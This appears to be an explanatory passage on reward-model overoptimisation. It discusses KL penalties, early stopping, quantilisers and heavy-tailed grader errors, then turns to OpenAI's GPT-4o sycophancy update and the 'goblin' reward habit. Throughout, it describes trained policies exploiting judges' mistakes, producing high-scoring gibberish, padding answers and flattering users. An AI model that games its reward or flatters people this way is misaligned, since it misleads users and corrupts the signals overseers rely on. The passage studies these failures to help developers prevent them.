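If mistakes far from the starting model's usual behavior are hard to reach, developers may be able to avoid many of them by limiting how far training moves the policy. They can do this with a KL penalty or by stopping training early.

Using a KL penalty may amount to stopping training early. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the reference score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle earlier, at a point that an unpenalised run also passed through. The penalty raised the small reward model's score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the reference score. The researchers cautioned that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

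Limiting the distance can still make a large difference, as the KL penalty did in the summarisation experiment by Xu and colleagues. But it is hard to know where to stop, because the grader's own score keeps rising after the reference score peaks. Developers therefore need a reference score to find the peak, which comes at very different times. Adv-RM's overtrained baseline rarely wrote terrible responses even well past its peak, whereas some policies with planted patterns were already exploiting their judges by step 40.

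Exposure could help to set a deadline. For the run with an exposure of 3.3, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* predicted in advance that exploitation would begin between steps 44 and 153, and it began at step 60. The paper predicted the right pattern in advance in nine of ten such runs, and in all nine the timing also fell within the predicted range. Such a deadline covers only patterns that somebody has thought to measure.

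Developers can also cap the reward, but a cap doesn't help when the reward function mistakenly gives a bad output full reward. The judges in these experiments could give only 0 or 1, so the reward was already capped, and the policies still exploited the judges' mistakes.

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers in 2016. They choose at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a base distribution, so no output can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under that distribution. Their KL divergence from the base distribution is ln(1/q), or 4.6 nats when q is 1%. Unlike a KL penalty, which limits only an average, a quantiliser limits the increase in probability for each output.

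The best-of-n experiments are a rough test of this idea, because the best of n responses resembles a random choice from the top 1/n. In those experiments, moderate selection improved the reference score and extreme selection reduced it. Choosing q for a quantiliser would likewise mean deciding how strongly to select.

### Errors with heavy tails

The difference between limiting an average and limiting every output matters when a grader makes rare but enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied rewards of the form

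reward = true value + error.

The error's distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that the error exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(tx) · P(error > x) grows without limit for every positive t.

Suppose the probability of an error above x is 1/x³. Errors above 1,000 then occur in one response in a billion and average 1,500 points. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 15 points of average reward. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.15. If instead one in 100,000 of its responses has an error above a million, it gains the same 15 points with a divergence of 0.0003. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, gaining 15 points from them would require a divergence of at least 112.5.

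With heavy-tailed errors, there are policies with an arbitrarily high reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, so a KL penalty cannot rule them out. If the true value has a light tail, these policies are hardly better than the starting model, because almost all their responses are ordinary. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, as it does when a reward model scores a language model, and that the starting model's rewards have a heavy tail and a finite average. It doesn't assume that the errors are independent of the true values.

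The proof does not show that training finds these policies. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that both the reward and the divergence would keep growing during training, which might let the true value improve. The search would also be hard in the example. At 256 responses per step, a policy would need an average of 3.9 million steps to produce its first response with an error above 1,000, and until then it would have no such reward to learn from.

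For light-tailed errors, they proved that weakening the KL penalty can raise the true value to any level, provided the errors are independent of the true values and the true value has no upper limit. The independence assumption is doubtful. Suppose a grader judges very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre answers that the grader happens to overrate, and stronger selection eventually stops finding better ones.

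Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score 16,000 chatbot responses, and the scores looked roughly normal. A search for high-scoring text yielded only small gains, and the text was extremely improbable. A policy that produced the best text from the search 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points. They could not rule out heavy tails, because a stronger search might find larger errors, as the later gibberish attack did in other reward models.

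This evidence suggests that heavy tails did not cause the falling curves that Gao and colleagues found, although their reward models may have differed from the open ones. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true values are linked, so that the features a policy exaggerates to gain undeserved points also make its answers worse. Gao and colleagues gave a similar explanation, that the policy moves beyond the examples the reward model learned from.

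If a future grader has heavy-tailed errors, other limits would work better than a KL penalty. A cap of 10 points on each response would reduce the gain from using an exploit 1% of the time from 15 points to at most 0.1. A quantiliser with q set to 1% could make the one-in-a-billion error at most a hundred times as common, which adds only about 0.00015 points. But a cap on profit gives an agent that trades stocks no incentive to account for the largest gains and losses. And if errors are heavy-tailed and independent of a true value with a much lighter tail, the average true value of a quantiliser's choices eventually falls back to that of the starting policy as q shrinks.

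### Gibberish, length and flattery

Limiting how far training can move a model from its starting point protects best against counterexamples that the starting model would almost never produce. The gibberish that outscored GPT-5 is an extreme case.

Long-windedness and flattery are different because chatbots already produce them. Suppose one in five of the starting model's answers flatters the user, and training raises this to every answer without changing anything else. The divergence is ln 5, or 1.6. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.16 points, so a slightly higher reward for flattery is enough to outweigh it. Early stopping doesn't help much either, because the policy produces plenty of flattering answers for training to reinforce from the first step.

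Gao and colleagues describe how a grader can come to prefer long answers. A reward model trained only on examples in which the longer answer is better can learn to favour longer answers in every case. The researchers had observed optimised policies writing very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. Correcting the training objective for length did not reduce overoptimisation in the experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and those allowed less divergence, relied more on simple features such as length. A tighter limit on divergence may therefore lead a policy to raise its score through more superficial features.

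### Flattery and goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

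The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI acknowledged that these ratings can favour agreeable answers. In its early assessment, it believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company didn't publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

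Before the release, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for flattery and went ahead with the release. The user trial measured ratings and preferences, which are close to what the new signal had rewarded. Developers cannot detect overoptimisation with a reference score that has the same bias as the reward.

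A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and traced the habit to a reward. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for this personality favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy answers as in others.

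The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit also spread to answers without it. OpenAI suspects a loop in which training rewarded the creature words, the model used them more often, and some of its answers then became examples for later fine-tuning. The company found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

The loop resembles the planting in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, except that nobody intended it. A pattern too rare for one model to exploit can become common enough for the next model to exploit if developers train it on the first model's outputs. A KL penalty would then offer little protection, because it measures distance from a starting model that already produces the pattern. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company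 added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of goblins.
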